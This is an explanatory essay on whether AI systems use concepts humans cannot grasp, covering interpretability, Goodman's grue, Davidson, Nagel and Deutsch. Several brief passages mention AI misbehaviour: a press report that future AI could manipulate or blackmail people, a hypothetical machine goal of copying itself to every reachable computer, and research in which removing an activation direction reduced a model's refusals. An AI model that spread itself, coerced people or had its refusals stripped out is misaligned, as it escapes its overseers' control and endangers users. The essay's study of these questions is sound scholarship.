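# Whether AI systems think in concepts unfamiliar to humans, and what that means for interpreting them

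## The four claims behind the word "alien"

Modern AI systems learn from data and develop ways of sorting cases that nobody wrote down. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how far these match human concepts, and the word "alien" now covers several different answers. A well-known example is a move by AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go, in its March 2016 match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Professional commentators at first thought the move, the thirty-seventh of the second game, was a mistake. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

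The program's makers could not at first explain the move either. David Silver, who led the project, understood it no better than the spectators did, according to a press report, *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). After the game he looked up the calculations and found that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move. Its training on games against itself had nonetheless led it to rate the move as likely to succeed. Silver now knew how the program had scored the move, but he still didn't have the kind of reason a Go teacher would give a pupil.

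### Networks, representations and interpretability

AlphaGo's judgement of moves came from neural networks, and so does the output of today's language models. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in many networks turns negative sums into zero. For example, a unit might receive the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and have the weights 1 and −1. If the left pixel's brightness is 0.9 and the right's is 0.2, the unit outputs 0.7. If the values are swapped, the sum is −0.7 and the unit outputs 0, as it does when the pixels are equally bright. It therefore responds only where the left pixel is brighter than the right, as at the edge of an object. The units' outputs are called activations. The next layer takes them as input, and the last layer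 produces the answer, such as "shoe" or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next piece of text.

During training, a learning algorithm compares the network's answer with the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but they usually don't choose what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to.

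The activations at one layer at a given moment form a list of numbers, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ), with thousands of entries in a large model. There are 2^*N* ways to divide *N* possible lists into two groups, and the network uses almost none of them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) therefore reserves the word "representation" for an internal structure that systematically tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and reproducibly takes part in the computation.

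The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns much the same idea into two tests. The part of the network must become active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must remove or alter the concept's effect on the network's answers. Units can pass the first test but fail the second. In one older image classifier, researchers could link up to 37 units to airplanes. Yet when follow-up work removed units from classifiers, performance on particular classes fell by only about 8 percent on average, though by half in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units did not represent the concept. A network may instead represent a concept as a pattern across many units, often a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a single distinction that a network represents, in this or some other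 form.

Interpretability research tries to describe such internal states in terms people can use. One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. A probe can show that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal state. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on language models that refuse harmful requests, in which researchers found a direction in the activations that affected refusals. Removing it substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. The researchers had located the direction and shown its effect, and they already had a word for it, "refusal".

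### Concepts, performance and competence

A concept is a way of sorting cases that a person or system can reuse across situations and that guides what it infers or does. In Freiesleben's example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. She may have only part of the concept, and be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody understands today.

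Performance is how well a system does on a given test, and competence is the underlying ability. A tired accountant who misadds a column is still competent, while a pupil who has memorised the answer sheet performs well but may not be able to add. Networks are often like the pupil. Freiesleben mentions classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If the test pictures have the same pattern of snow, such a classifier can score as well as one that uses the animal's shape.

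### The four claims

Someone who calls a machine alien may be asserting any of the following:

1. Machines and people have different abilities.
2. Machines and people use different procedures.
3. Machines use concepts that people do not now have (unfamiliar concepts).
4. Some of those concepts matter to the machine's computation and lie beyond human grasp, even with time, tools and good explanations (alien concepts in the strict sense).

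A pocket calculator shows that abilities and procedures can differ from people's while every concept is familiar. It multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than people do, and it uses a different method. Someone multiplying 13 by 24 on paper recalls products from the times table and carries digits. A simple calculator of the classic design has no times table, so it adds 13 four times to get 52, shifts 13 one place to the left to get 130, and adds 130 to 52 twice to get 312. But this procedure uses only digits, place value and addition, and engineers understood each step before they built the machine. If a calculator has concepts at all, which one may doubt, they are its designers' concepts.

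Each step up the list needs another premise. Inferring that a machine uses a different procedure because it has a different ability requires ruling out that it does what people do, but with more speed, more memory or fewer mistakes. For example, a patient clerk who follows a calculator's steps on paper will get the same answers, but more slowly.

Equal performance is also a poor guide to what goes on inside a network. Freiesleben criticizes an inference he considers widespread in machine learning, that if a network can do a task for which people use certain concepts, it must have developed the same concepts. His example is a network that sorts pictures into sweaters and shoes. It might use overall shape, which defines the two classes, or shoelaces and pleats, which people also use as cues. It might instead use a fabric texture that is typical of sweaters but that people do not rely on, or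 a background colour that happens to accompany shoes in this set of pictures. Any of these could produce a good score on pictures from the same set.

An unfamiliar procedure involves an unfamiliar concept only if the system internally relies on a distinction that people do not have. A new arrangement of familiar steps is not enough. Freiesleben's sweater texture may not meet this condition. He offers it as an example of the reliable concepts that networks learn and humans do not use, but a knitter may well have a word for it, and by Freiesleben's own definition, one knitter who can talk about the texture makes the concept human. People can have a concept without using it for the task at hand.

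The last step, from unfamiliar to alien, requires assuming that people could never acquire the concept, however much teaching, instruments or patience they had. As the smartphone example shows, lacking a concept now is little evidence that people could never acquire it. Artiles and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues discuss, even use "alien" with the opposite assumption. Their "alien space of science" consists of research directions that are coherent but that existing research communities are unlikely to come up with. Once somebody states such an idea, scientists can evaluate it like any other.

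Most of the inferences in the other direction are valid. If people cannot grasp a concept, then they lack it, and a machine that relies on a concept people lack is not following a human procedure. But a machine that follows a nonhuman procedure may still have the same abilities as people, because two quite different procedures can succeed and fail on the same cases.

Separating these four claims makes Move 37 look less decisive than its reputation suggests. AlphaGo won the match four games to one, so it was the stronger player in that match. Its procedure was also plainly unlike a person's, because it combined networks with a systematic search through possible continuations and had practised on a huge number of games against itself. But the move's rarity among human moves cannot by itself show that it depended on a concept no human has. The estimated chance of a human playing it was one in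 ten thousand, and Google, DeepMind's owner, gives the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the one he won.

The match also doesn't suggest anything beyond human understanding. Fan Hui, a professional player who advised the AlphaGo team, called move 37 "not a human move" but also called it beautiful. However, appreciating a move after it is played is easier than having the concept needed to find it, and we can't tell from AlphaGo's moves alone whether it used such a concept.

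The claim about abilities also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, total non-overlap, is that people and machines share no abilities. No system trained on human tasks could show this, because its training succeeds only if it learns to do something people also do. This is true even of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random play and learned without human games, because it still learned to play Go. The weak version, partial non-overlap, is that people and machines share some abilities while each has others that the other lacks. The extent of partial non-overlap has to be measured for each system, and any amount of it is compatible with shared concepts.

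### How speakers slide between the claims

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, brought the word "alien" back into wider use with *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). The phrase appears only in the title, though the text closes with a warning about "an alien intellect exceeding our own". His claim is partly about origin, since he writes that AI is "grown more than designed", the product of a simple optimisation step repeated on a hard-to-imagine amount of computing power. He also claims partial non-overlap in abilities. Machine intelligence, he writes, is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and it need not match people at everything to become very useful or very dangerous. His warning that machines may not generalise from human principles as people do comes closer to a claim about procedures. He writes that these systems work through abstract concepts,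 but he never claims that people lack those concepts.

Pachocki writes in the essay that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside such a system, in a process similar to neuroscience, but that, as in neuroscience, "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". The comparison is a reason not to read this as the stronger claim that the system uses alien concepts, since nobody can fully describe the workings of a human brain either, and human brains use human concepts. A system can be too complicated to describe as a whole even if every distinction in it is familiar.

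Press reports interpreted the essay differently. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* focused on abilities, describing an intellect that might exceed human capabilities. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development* focused on procedures, saying that the models' internal reasoning can differ significantly from human cognition. The Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), gave the strongest version, opening with the claim that humans are fundamentally unable to understand this mind in full. Pachocki's remark was about the limits of present descriptions, but the article turned it into a limit of the human mind.

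Pierucci and colleagues sort the uses of the word more carefully, and classify Pachocki's as a claim about capability. They also distinguish goals from concepts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss one hypothesis about language models, that the friendly assistant is a role played by an underlying agent whose psychology and goals could be "alien or inscrutable". But an unwelcome goal can still be easy to describe with familiar concepts. For example, a machine's goal might be to copy itself to every computer it can reach.

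Their own subject is xeno-representations, their term for distinctions that a model uses and for which "no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire". Read literally, this covers concepts people don't have now but might acquire later. Yet they introduce it as "a stronger possibility" than cases that do not require "a concept that humans are themselves incapable of representing", which sounds like a permanent limit. The two readings call for different evidence. If researchers found a stable distinction that a model used and that had no human name, they would have good reason to think the concept unfamiliar, but they still would not know whether people could learn it.

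## Ways in which a concept can be unfamiliar

A distinction with no human name may lack only the name, or it may have a form that no human language could express. The possibilities run roughly from the mildest to the strongest:

1. People have the concept but no single word for it.
2. Nobody has thought of the concept, but anyone can follow it once told.
3. The concept is too long or many-sided for a person to hold in mind.
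4. The concept sorts things in a way that looks arbitrary to people.
5. The concept belongs to none of the logical categories that human languages use.
6. The representation has no truth conditions, so nothing would make it true or false.

The order is only rough, because the first four kinds differ in what they sort and the last two differ in their form. A concept with an ordinary form can be too large for anyone to learn, and people routinely use some expressions that have no truth conditions.

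### Missing words and untried combinations

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, while English speakers call both "blue". Pierucci and colleagues use this example to distinguish having a word from having a representation. An English speaker can still sort paint samples into light blue and dark blue. If researchers found a feature in a network that responded only to lighter blues, they would need two words to name it in English, but the concept would still be familiar.

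A concept that nobody has thought of is a little more remote. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for research ideas of this kind. A language model broke 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of technique, and a clustering program grouped the recurring statements into 273 "idea atoms". The system treats a research idea as a small set of these atoms.

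Two further models score each set. One learns which atoms tend to appear in the same paper and gives a coherence score. The other compares the set with the atoms that each of 39,791 authors has used, and gives an availability score. It takes the median over the closest-matching authors, so that one researcher with very broad interests cannot make an idea count as available. The system puts both scores on a common scale and ranks the sets by

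(1 − β) × coherence − β × availability,

where β, a number between 0 and 1, controls how hard the search pushes away from what existing researchers would propose.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025. They then compared its 10,000 highest-ranked three-atom sets, out of 1,143,135, with papers published in 2025. At β = 0 the list contained 762 of the 2,424 sets that appeared that year, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of these were new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three atoms. At β = 0.4 the list contained 453 of the 2,424, of which 40 were new, and at β = 0.9 it contained none. The test counts only combinations that people published within a year, so it can only confirm ideas that people were about to reach anyway. The zero at β = 0.9 could mean that the ideas were too far from anyone's expertise,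 or just that they were bad.

The system is also limited to recombining concepts already in the literature, as its makers acknowledge. Its products are unfamiliar in the way a mermaid was before anyone described one. Pierucci and colleagues use mermaids to argue that a representation can be new without being outside human thought, because anyone who knows what a human and a fish are can understand a mermaid.

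### Concepts too large to hold in mind

A concept can also be made of familiar parts but be too large for a person to use unaided. A network of 30 units, each either on or off, has 2³⁰ possible states, or a little over a billion. Someone could sort these states into two groups by tossing a coin for each one. The shortest complete description of the grouping would almost certainly be a list of about a billion yes-or-no entries, which fills 134 megabytes. Nobody could learn that list, even though each entry is easy to understand.

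Pierucci and colleagues point out that because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, a real network has a finite number of possible states, and in principle someone could write out any way of sorting them. But the description might be too long for scientists ever to use. Since a network uses almost none of these sortings, a more realistic case is a hypothetical feature that Pierucci and colleagues call a "syntactic braid". It tracks a joint relation between clause depth, word position, punctuation and text length, and changing the feature shifts all four together. A linguist knows each of the four quantities but has no grammatical category for the relation between them.

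Whether people can understand such a feature depends on what help they may use. A reader can't follow a four-way relation while reading, but a computer program could calculate and draw it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list limited memory, processing power and attention among human handicaps, and ask what people could understand with concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. A concept's size makes it alien in the strict sense only if no shorter description and no tool would let people understand it.

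### Grue

Some concepts are easy to define but seem to group the wrong things together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before that date, or if it is green and nobody does.

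| Emerald | First examined | Colour | Grue? | Bleen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2019 | green | yes | no |
| B | 2026 | green | yes | no |
| C | 2031 | green | no | yes |
| D | 2031 | blue | yes | no |

Until 2030, people can have seen only emeralds like A and B, each of which is green and also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2031. These will look like C if all emeralds are green, and like D if all emeralds are grue. Neither case requires a stone to change colour. Emerald A will still be grue in 2040, because someone examined it before 2030 and it was green.

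Everybody expects C, but the rule "every examined emerald has had this property, so the others have it too" supports both predictions. Goodman concluded that sound induction needs the right categories as well as the right rule.

Grue can't be dismissed just because its definition combines two colours and a date. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* recounts Goodman's reply that someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before 2030 and bleen". This definition picks out the green items in the table: A and B satisfy its first half, C satisfies its second, and D satisfies neither. To that person, green would be the concept that combines two colours and a date, so the definitions alone can't show which concept is the natural one.

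Grue is now familiar to philosophers, and most people can apply it after reading the definition, but nobody starts to expect blue emeralds in 2031. Since a concept guides what its user infers, a person who can define grue but never uses it to make predictions has acquired only part of it. People could likewise grasp only part of a feature in a network. For example, Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature, the "echoid", that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a certain letter. Researchers could state this pattern exactly and predict its effects without understanding why anything would group texts that way.

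*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes a harder case. People in some community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some places where it is present: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, or an undetected one that needs only a name. But it might also be a cause that fits no existing category, such as "disease" or "violence", so researchers would struggle even to work out what sort of thing to look for.

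In that last version, by assumption, no word or combination of words in our language matches the factor. This makes it more remote from our concepts than grue, which we can define in one sentence. But Cappelen and Dever point out that researchers would still know the system was sorting things into those with the factor and those without it. Researchers could study examples, or settle for the nearest concept of their own.

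### Unfamiliar logical forms

Neither grue nor the unnamed cause of death is alien in the sense that the philosopher Matti Eklund uses in *AI and Alien Languages*, which concerns structure. "This emerald is grue" has the same structure as "this emerald is green". In both, one expression picks out an object and a predicate sorts it. Grue-like predicates may be so strange that people could never learn them in practice, but Eklund still counts them as ordinary predicates. A language that differed from English only by containing them would just have an odd vocabulary. He even thinks some human language might contain simple words that would seem grue-like to outsiders.

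Eklund calls a language "alien" only if its structure differs from that of familiar languages in one of two ways. A *subsententially* alien language has sentences that are true or false, but their parts are not names, predicates or anything else in familiar grammars. A *sententially* alien language has no such sentences, only some counterpart without truth conditions. This use of "alien" differs from the strict sense, because a predicate that humans could never learn could still fail to be alien in Eklund's sense, and humans might be able to learn a language that is alien in his sense.

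Cappelen and Dever illustrate an unfamiliar form with an imagined AI system that makes maps. Even its first maps need not work like sentences, which name things and attribute properties to them. The system can also redesign its methods to represent its surroundings better. It adopts projections that look less and less natural to people, represents distances in a non-Euclidean geometry, merges spatial, temporal and political relations, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might eventually not recognise the results as maps.

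The example combines several changes, and the lack of names and predicates may be the least troublesome. People read weather charts and underground maps without first turning them into sentences, so a representation can differ from language and still be usable. The later changes would confuse people, particularly if no symbol kept a meaning they could learn separately.

Sentences can also look alien but express familiar thoughts. Eklund discusses a suggestion, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that a language might build whole sentences from expressions of a single type, such as "Socrates Plato" or "mortal senile wise". A community could easily adopt the convention that two names side by side mean that the things named are identical, or that a row of predicates means that something has all the listed properties.

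A language devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo is harder to reduce in this way. Each of its strings corresponds to a set of possible situations, and its symbols work more like coordinates than like names and predicates. A latitude and a longitude, for instance, together specify a place, but neither names or describes it. Eklund raises two doubts even about this language. Anyone can pair strings with sets of situations, so the strings may need something more to represent anything. If they do represent something, their structure may be less alien than it looks.

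Eklund considers, without endorsing it, an approach that looks at what happens in the speaker's mind. If a speaker of the two-name language translates "Socrates Plato" into an inner thought of the form "Socrates is identical to Plato", only the sentence is strange. If the inner thought also consists of two parts of the same type and no relation, the thought is strange too. For an AI system, this approach would require evidence about its internal computation, not just its sentences, because, as Cappelen and Dever stress, a system can produce good English without its outputs having their English meanings. Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. He calls his suggestion that language models might already use one "speculation".

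### Representations without truth conditions

The truth conditions of a sentence are the circumstances in which it would be true. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if the outputs of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, meant anything, they might have had a kind of meaning without truth conditions. An output might have been a constraint on probabilities, for example, or a rule for updating a running record. An instruction such as "treat rain as twice as likely as snow" can be sensible or foolish, but it isn't true or false.

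Eklund notes that a lack of truth conditions need not be very strange. Expressivist philosophers think that some ordinary talk, such as moral talk, expresses attitudes instead of stating facts. "Ouch" is an uncontroversial case, since it expresses pain without reporting it. Something that described the world, as "the emerald is green" does, but had no truth conditions would be more alien. As a step in that direction, Eklund mentions philosophers who explained the meaning of a sentence by what would prove it, and suggests that one could do this without appealing to truth.

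A network's internal states could be only so strange and still count as representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the requirement that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. This means researchers must be able to make the network more likely to treat an input as having the property when it doesn't, by inserting the pattern while the network processes that input. A pattern that can misrepresent a property can be judged for accuracy even if it isn't true or false, just as a map can be more or less accurate without being true or false. If the requirement is right, researchers can start interpreting even the strangest representation by looking for cases in which it misleads the network.

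### Two ways of drawing the overlap

Whether a concept counts as shared, unfamiliar or alien also depends on how one defines those categories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two overlapping sets, C_M for the concepts that the machine understands and C_H for those that people understand. With effort or a good explanation, people could learn some of the concepts that only the machine understands (C_M \ C_H). Alien concepts, C_A, are those in C_M \ C_H that people cannot translate into their own terms.

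Pierucci and colleagues define M as the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The rest, X = M \ H, consists of xeno-representations. The scheme has no separate set for human concepts.

Suppose a network that sorts pictures has three concepts. People already have the first, the concept of an edge. They lack the second (feature 12) but could learn it, and they could never learn the third (feature 40). People also have the concept of jealousy, which the network lacks.

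| Concept | Place in the overlapping sets | Place in the nested sets |
|---|---|---|
| edge | shared part of C_M and C_H | H |
| jealousy | only in C_H | outside the diagram |
| feature 12 | C_M \ C_H, but not C_A | X |
| feature 40 | C_A | X |

The nested sets show how much of the network people can interpret, which here is one concept out of three. They don't show how much of human thought the network shares, since they would look the same if people had ten thousand further concepts that the network lacked. If the network lost features 12 and 40, it would have only one concept left, as the overlapping sets would make clear. But in the nested sets H would equal M, which might wrongly suggest that people and the network think alike.

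The nested sets suit Pierucci and colleagues' purpose, which is to find out what people miss when they interpret a model. The paper takes no position on whether a model could capture everything people can think. But only the overlapping sets can represent the claim that people and machines share some concepts and that each also has concepts the other lacks.

The nested sets also group feature 12 with feature 40, so the term "xeno-representation" covers both. The boundary between H and X is uncertain too. Pierucci and colleagues begin their list of possible xeno-representations with the echoid, which they say people can describe completely in human terms. Under their definition of H, that seems to be a reason to leave it off the list. They may mean that a description is not yet a concept, since someone can define grue without thinking with it, but then some xeno-representations would be no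 stranger than grue.

### Halfway between love and Gödel's theorem

Pierucci and colleagues offer one example that seems certain to fall outside human concepts. They ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If a network represents love by one list of activations, *z*_A, and the theorem by another, *z*_B, then the formula

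*z*(α) = (1 − α)*z*_A + α*z*_B

gives a path from love to the theorem as α goes from 0 to 1. With only two numbers in each list, love might be (0.8, 0.2) and the theorem (0.2, 0.6). The midpoint is then (0.5, 0.4). People can name several stages between love and hate, such as affection, ambivalence and dislike, but they have no name for this one.

However, the formula gives a midpoint for any two lists. A network that represents 10,000 concepts has almost 50 million pairs of them, and each pair has a midpoint whether or not the network uses it. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a midpoint's existence is not interesting in itself. They consider a midpoint relevant if it lies in a stable region, takes part in later computation, changes the output systematically or responds consistently to interventions.

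Some of these tests are too easy to pass. If researchers pushed a network's state halfway from love towards the theorem, its output would probably change in a systematic way just because the new state contains half of each. For example, its stories about couples might start to mention proofs. Better evidence would be that the network enters the region around this midpoint by itself when it reads ordinary text, and then does something that researchers would not predict from love and the theorem alone. Researchers would also have to find the region's boundary, because a concept sorts cases, and a single point cannot do that until they know which other states belong with it.

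Even if the midpoint passed these stricter tests, it could still belong to one of the mild kinds. In the imagined experiment, the model's descriptions of relationships first become organised around consistency and limitation, and later refer to themselves more often. These ideas are familiar. A novelist could combine them in the thought that a couple can never prove from the inside that their love is sound, and readers would understand it as easily as they understand a mermaid. At a further stage, a regularity for which people have no concept links affection, proof and contradiction. That stage would matter, but the example only assumes that it happens. The regularity might be a grue-like rule, or it might be as hard to define as the cause of the falling lifespans. In either case its logical form would be familiar, because "this passage has the property" would still be an ordinary sentence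 with an ordinary predicate.

Another hypothetical feature in the same paper is a better candidate, because the example starts from a group of cases. The feature responds to deceptive promises, chord sequences that seem about to end and then move elsewhere, exceptions that change how a legal rule applies, late branches that change a program's result, and pictures whose apparent subject turns out to be background. People would describe the group as "overturned expectations". Researchers could test whether the feature is anything more than that by looking for overturned expectations it doesn't respond to, and for cases it responds to in which nobody expected anything.

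## Whether there can be concepts humans could never grasp

Tests like these could show that a feature is more than "overturned expectations", but not that people will never understand it, because a better explanation might succeed where earlier ones failed. The claim that some concepts are alien in the strict sense therefore depends on general arguments about languages, minds and networks. Several of these arguments are older than today's networks and were originally about foreign cultures or the limits of science.

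### Recognising a concept that nobody can translate

The philosopher Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of a system of concepts completely different from our own. His argument has four steps:

1. Systems of concepts go with languages, and speakers share a system if they can translate each other's languages. A completely alien system would therefore need a language that we could not translate.
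2. Sounds or marks are language only if whoever produces them has many precise beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must present herself as believing it, and must intend to.
3. We can't credit anyone with such precise beliefs and intentions unless we can translate her words.
4. So any evidence that we can't translate some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't language.

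Davidson admits that it would be unsatisfactory to make translatability into our own language the test of being a language without giving a reason. The link between translation and belief is supposed to supply that reason, but he concedes that the case remains obscure until someone says more about the link. He therefore also attacks the idea that an alien system of concepts might fit experience in its own way. He argues that a theory that fits all the evidence is just a true theory, and that we have no idea what truth would be in a language we couldn't translate.

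A chain of translations doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that they were translating anything. We might have mistranslated their remark. People would face the same question if one AI system told them that another's concepts were beyond human understanding.

The argument so far concerns complete failure of translation, where no significant range of sentences can be translated. Networks that learn from human text and pictures are more likely to be cases of partial failure, with many concepts we share and a few strange ones. Davidson discusses partial failure more briefly. He argues that two speakers can use what they share to describe how they differ, but that nothing then settles whether they differ in their concepts or only in their beliefs. According to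 the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that we could never be entitled to attribute radically different concepts or beliefs to others.

Cappelen and Dever have two replies. First, we may try to translate and fail. We might see that some activity is intelligent, is guided by beliefs and desires, and sorts objects into categories, yet find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, we may be unable to begin translating, because Davidson's method of interpretation applies only to speakers with beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and have states that only resemble beliefs.

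The first reply contradicts Davidson's third step, because it implies that we can recognise a mind at work without being able to say exactly what it thinks. The second reply is riskier, because Davidson could accept it and conclude that a system without beliefs has no concepts at all. But that conclusion depends on the assumption that concepts require language and belief. If a concept is just a reusable way of sorting cases, researchers can look for one without interpreting anything the system says.

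Researchers also have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. Pierucci and colleagues separate designating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a pattern of activations and measure its effects before they know what it distinguishes, so they could have good evidence for a concept that nobody has translated. Davidson's argument is more convincing against someone who claims to know that nobody will ever translate it.

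Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, defends the kind of view that Davidson attacked. She argues that the abstractions of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, are incommensurable with human ones. The term comes from ancient Greek mathematics, where two lengths were incommensurable if they had no common unit. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to successive scientific theories in 1962, and Fazi extends it to people and machines. She argues that conveying an abstraction requires shared experience, and that people and computing machines have none, so people can't measure a machine's abstractions against their own.

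Fazi's example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten zeros. A person might notice that a zero looks like a vertical oval, while the network detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels in tables of numbers. Fazi claims that people could not have formed the network's representations. She suggests that researchers who look inside the network may find nothing they can translate into human concepts.

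People can learn what another creature distinguishes without sharing its experience. Biologists, for example, can find out which echoes a bat tells apart by testing how it responds to them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" that objective knowledge of this kind leaves out what it is like to be a bat. He may be right, but a concept in a neural network only has to sort cases, so a person could grasp it without knowing what being a network is like, if it is like anything.

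Fazi also reports a point of Kuhn's that weakens her conclusion. People may be able to interpret a term even if they can't translate it into their own language. Modern chemistry has no equivalent for "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, but students can still learn how those chemists used the word. In the Greek case, the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit, but people can compare them and work out that the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long. Fazi writes that people cannot express the machines' abstractions "at present", which shows only that these abstractions are unfamiliar. To show that they are alien, she would need the premise about shared experience.

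### The limits of human minds

Nagel took up the more general question in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), arguing against Davidson's view. He noted that someone whose mental age stays at nine will never understand Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, the theorem would still be true even though nobody could understand it, and a philosopher among them who suspected that some truths were beyond them all would be right. Normal adults might be in the same position compared with some more capable mind.

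The story shows that a mind can have limits it can't describe, so the idea of concepts humans could never grasp is coherent. But it doesn't show that normal adults have such limits. Adults might be able to grasp any concept, given enough time and help, because they have something a nine-year-old lacks.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human minds are products of biology too, so McGinn argued that they are probably also closed to some properties. He proposed that one of these is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he argued that concepts built from either source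 would never capture the connection between them.

Physics counts against this argument, because people have used mathematics to form concepts, such as curved space-time, that neither introspection nor the senses supply directly. The argument also applies poorly to neural networks, because people aren't missing a source of information about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know a network's weights and layout exactly, can calculate its output for any input, and can intervene on any part of it as precisely as they like. If people can't grasp a network's concept, the obstacle must be their memory, their time, or their ability to turn information into understanding.

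The physicist David Deutsch accepts limits of memory and speed but no others. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he called people "universal explainers", by analogy with universal computers. A simple calculator can't play chess however long it runs, but a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time. Beyond that threshold, better machines are only faster or larger. The analogy suggests the following argument:

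1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough memory and time.
2. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any program, and so is universal too.
3. Understanding something is a kind of computation.
4. So, given enough memory and time, a person can carry out whatever computation another mind carries out when it understands something.

Some philosophers would reject the third premise, but even if it is true, the conclusion is weaker than Deutsch's claim. A clerk who worked through a network's arithmetic by hand would get the network's answer without learning what distinctions the network had used to reach it. Because people can follow a procedure without understanding it, Deutsch also needs to assume that whenever a procedure has an explanation, people can find one they understand.

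Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for most important behaviour. They offer no arguments for either form and leave proof or refutation to others. They argue that interpretability research depends on some version being true, which is a reason to hope the principle holds but isn't evidence for it.

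They also leave the complexity classes undefined, and the principle's meaning depends on them. If the class contained only systems that people can explain, the strong form would be trivially true. If it contained every system that could ever learn to solve new problems, the strong form would be a bold claim that needs a great deal of support.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of learning does give optimists some support. A network can handle new cases only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For instance, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A network trained on random data may memorise it, but has nothing to generalise. So the concepts of a network that generalises well are unlikely to be patternless lists. But a short description can still be unintelligible. As Ayonrinde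 and Jaburi note, a compressed computer file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original.

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Schwartz (2022) argues that people should give up expecting to understand AI in human terms, partly because of its scale. He puts the human brain at about 100 trillion synapses, a cat's at 10 trillion and a honeybee's at 1 billion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. He estimated that such models were growing tenfold each year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. He argues that we shouldn't expect a much larger machine to be able to explain itself to us, just as we don't expect to teach calculus to a cat.

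But size is a poor guide to whether people can understand something. Biologists still can't fully explain the brain of a honeybee, while anyone can understand a very large machine that repeats one simple operation. The comparison with cats also assumes that people are to machines as cats are to people, which Deutsch denies.

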